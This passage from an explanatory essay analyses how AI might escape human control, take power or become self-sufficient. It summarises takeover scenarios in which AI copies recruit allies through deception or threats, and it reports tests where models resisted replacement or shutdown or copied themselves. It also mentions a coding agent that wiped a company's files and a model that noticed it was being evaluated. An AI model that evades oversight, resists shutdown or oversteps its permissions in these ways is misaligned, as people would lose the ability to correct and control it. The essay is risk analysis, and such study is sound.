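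Autonomy is probably the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to add. He notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in other software. Bengio and colleagues describe projects in which agents have earned cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend considering not just the model but also where people use it, what resources it can reach and what they have authorised it to do. They also warn that a future system might manipulate its users into giving it more access. A user might make a chatbot autonomous by changing a setting, but nobody can make a driving system general that easily.

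### Catastrophe, escape and survival

Causing a catastrophe, escaping correction and surviving without people require different capabilities.

| Outcome | What the AI needs | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a catastrophe | Enough skill for one very harmful task, or a critical role in which it malfunctions | Goals of its own, generality, a body |
| Escaping correction | Long-term planning and action, ways to evade oversight and resist correction, access to computers | A body, as long as people keep the computers running |
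| Surviving without people | Long-term planning and action, plus machines that can handle power, mining, chip-making and repairs | Influence on people |

The requirements for escape largely follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists the abilities to conceal behaviour from oversight, to plan and act autonomously in complex environments, and to evade attempts to regain control. Bengio and colleagues add persuasion, cyberattacks, AI research, and acquiring money and computing power. Neither list includes good vision or physical dexterity.

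In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that evidence for all these abilities was growing, but that current systems still weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control. Some of the tests behind such judgements have become less reliable. Apollo Research concluded that its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't provide dependable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

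### Jaggedness as protection and danger

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, think uneven abilities could make a system either safer or more dangerous. A highly jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields by itself. It would need people to do what it can't, and they would probably supervise it more closely. Such a system arguably poses less risk of autonomous loss of control than a smooth one, whose strengths and weaknesses resemble those of people.

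A system with superhuman skill at coding or science might have very little common sense. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. Such a system might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. A mild example may be the coding agent that wiped out a software company's files in July 2025, which Bengio and colleagues cite.

Both claims can be true, because poor judgement makes accidents more likely and a long, secret campaign less likely. It also matters which ability is missing. An agent that keeps losing track of its plan is probably easier to switch off, whereas being unable to fold laundry doesn't make it any easier.

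The effect of jaggedness also depends on whether the system has help. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and fails if any step fails. Two systems both average an 80% success rate per step.

| System | Success rate on each step | Whole plan, alone | Whole plan, if a person does the weakest step with 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 80% on all five | 32.8% | 38.9% |
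| Jagged | 95% on four, 20% on one | 16.3% | 77.4% |

Working alone, the smooth system is twice as likely as the jagged one to succeed, but help on one step reverses that ratio. A low capability floor therefore protects well against a system acting alone, but much less well against a criminal who uses the system or a system that has recruited a helper.

Morris and colleagues want developers to track the floor as well as the peaks. Company safety frameworks mostly cover peaks, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. But a complex attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor could be a warning that a model is becoming able to carry out whole plans. Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely. This is plausible, since scores on text and coding tests tend to rise together, but they present no data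 on whether the floor predicts harm and call for research on this.

An AI's lowest score across all human abilities would be a poor warning sign for loss of control. If physical manipulation counts, every chatbot without a robot scores zero, however good it is at hacking. The lowest score across only the abilities that a particular plan requires would be more useful. Even then, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, people who watch only the lowest score could be unprepared for a sudden peak in another ability.

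They expect AI capabilities to remain uneven, but mention that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. The protection this unevenness provides would then disappear when people needed it most.

### Taking power without a body

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Technology research usually involves experiments, so an AI without a body would need people or robots to run a laboratory for it. It could do much of the rest through a computer.

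Bostrom also thought that an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to get others. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's page on his chapter, gives the example of an AI that is good enough at AI research to build its own social skills. One reader suggests in the comments that an extremely persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that hacking could bring in money. Using one ability to gain others or money in this way requires the first ability to be extreme. Today's chatbots can shift strangers' opinions about a policy, mostly temporarily, but persuading a company's engineers to work against their employer is much harder.

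Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded work on AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need superpowers. Systems no more capable than people could win if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. If training takes *C* calculations and each copy needs *r* calculations per second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

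*N* = *C* / (*r* × 31.5 million),

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy, *N* is about 317 million. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The result is very sensitive to running costs. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would be only about 3 million.

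In his scenario, the copies earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine offers. The allies rent property and servers, which would officially belong to people and so attract little suspicion. The AIs could then recruit more allies, build robots and develop weapons. He compares them to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and therefore about AI without bodies.

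Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will cooperate with one another, and leaves the reasons to other essays. With those assumptions, his comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks software can't be dangerous without a body. But it leaves out a major weakness of the AIs, which is that they would run on computers that need electricity, cooling and repairs on Earth, whereas people on another planet would have their own food and power.

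An AI that relied on human technicians could face the kind of resistance that Wolfgang Kapp met when he and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920. Workers responded with a general strike that shut down transport and electricity, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. But many dictators have relied on other people for technical work and still ruled for decades, by paying or frightening them. An AI might also hide from its workers whom they were working for.

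*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which AI takes power while it still needs people. Two AI systems declare themselves the new government, and a minority of people side with them, including employees of a robot manufacturer. After a global war, the systems secretly build enough robots to run an economy without people, and only then kill the survivors. The story shows why an AI's early dependence on people wouldn't guarantee their safety later, though it isn't evidence that this scenario is likely.

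### Evidence from attacks and tests

In a 2025 campaign, attackers used Claude to break into a few organisations, which required no physical manipulation by the AI. This suggests that AI can carry out much of a real attack through software alone. But people started the campaign and made its most important decisions, so it doesn't show that an AI could take or keep power by itself.

Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's response as an example of how monitoring users can help, since the company reported detecting and blocking the attempt. Such monitoring doesn't work when people download a model and run it on their own machines, because its developer can't see what they do.

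Tests provide more direct evidence about escape. In some, AI systems have used their limited abilities to undermine control, for example to avoid being replaced. Researchers have also studied whether agents can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues describe the results as early evidence about particular abilities, so a system that can copy itself in a test may still lack other abilities it would need to escape.

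### Running the power stations

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post from Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a milestone for when AI would no longer need people. AI would reach it when AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. Just to keep running, the systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power stations.

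Cotra's self-sufficiency milestone depends on what companies have deployed as well as on what AI can do. A brilliant AI might not survive without people if they had always repaired the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, is far more sceptical. In his conversation with Cotra for Asterisk, he puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He points out that a robot isn't economical if its elbow motor wears out every week. Many jobs are also in awkward places, so even if a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry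 vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

Cotra replies that chip-making is so profitable that companies will train AI on workers' unwritten knowledge. More capable systems could also learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and experimenting. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asks about industries further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots far better than those of 2026, unless AI invents some other technology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves.

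Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000. To fall from 30 million to 1,000 within ten years, the number would have to halve about every eight months. Cotra wants researchers to track this number, because once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could sustain it. Lee doubts that AI could get by with so few, because the necessary jobs are spread all over the world.

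Self-sufficiency could also come gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a hypothetical machine settlement on Mars that becomes less dependent on Earth in stages, over decades or a century. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that she expects AI to surpass people at AI research before it can take over the physical work of making chips and power. There could then be a period when AI is much better than people at planning but still needs them for physical work. She thinks AI could plausibly take over the world during such a period and keep control, so waiting for self-sufficiency before adding safeguards would be a mistake.

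She also argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. This holds for a system that aims to keep running and understands what it depends on. The argument doesn't rule out everyone being killed by a malfunction, or by a system that could achieve its goal before the power failed.

### When people depend on AI

People can also lose control because they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which a system undermines people's attempts to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal right and the technical ability to switch a system off, but no workable way to manage without it.

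Suppose a bank's payment system develops a fault that costs $10 million a day, and switching the system off would cost $50 million a day. The bank will probably leave it on. If a tested backup reduced the cost of switching off to $5 million a day, the bank would have good reason to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping such backups, as well as staff who still know how to do the work.

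The system in this example doesn't have to resist anyone, and it can be as narrow as the self-driving car. A city that had sold its buses and come to rely on such cars might find it almost impossible to withdraw them, even though they could only drive.
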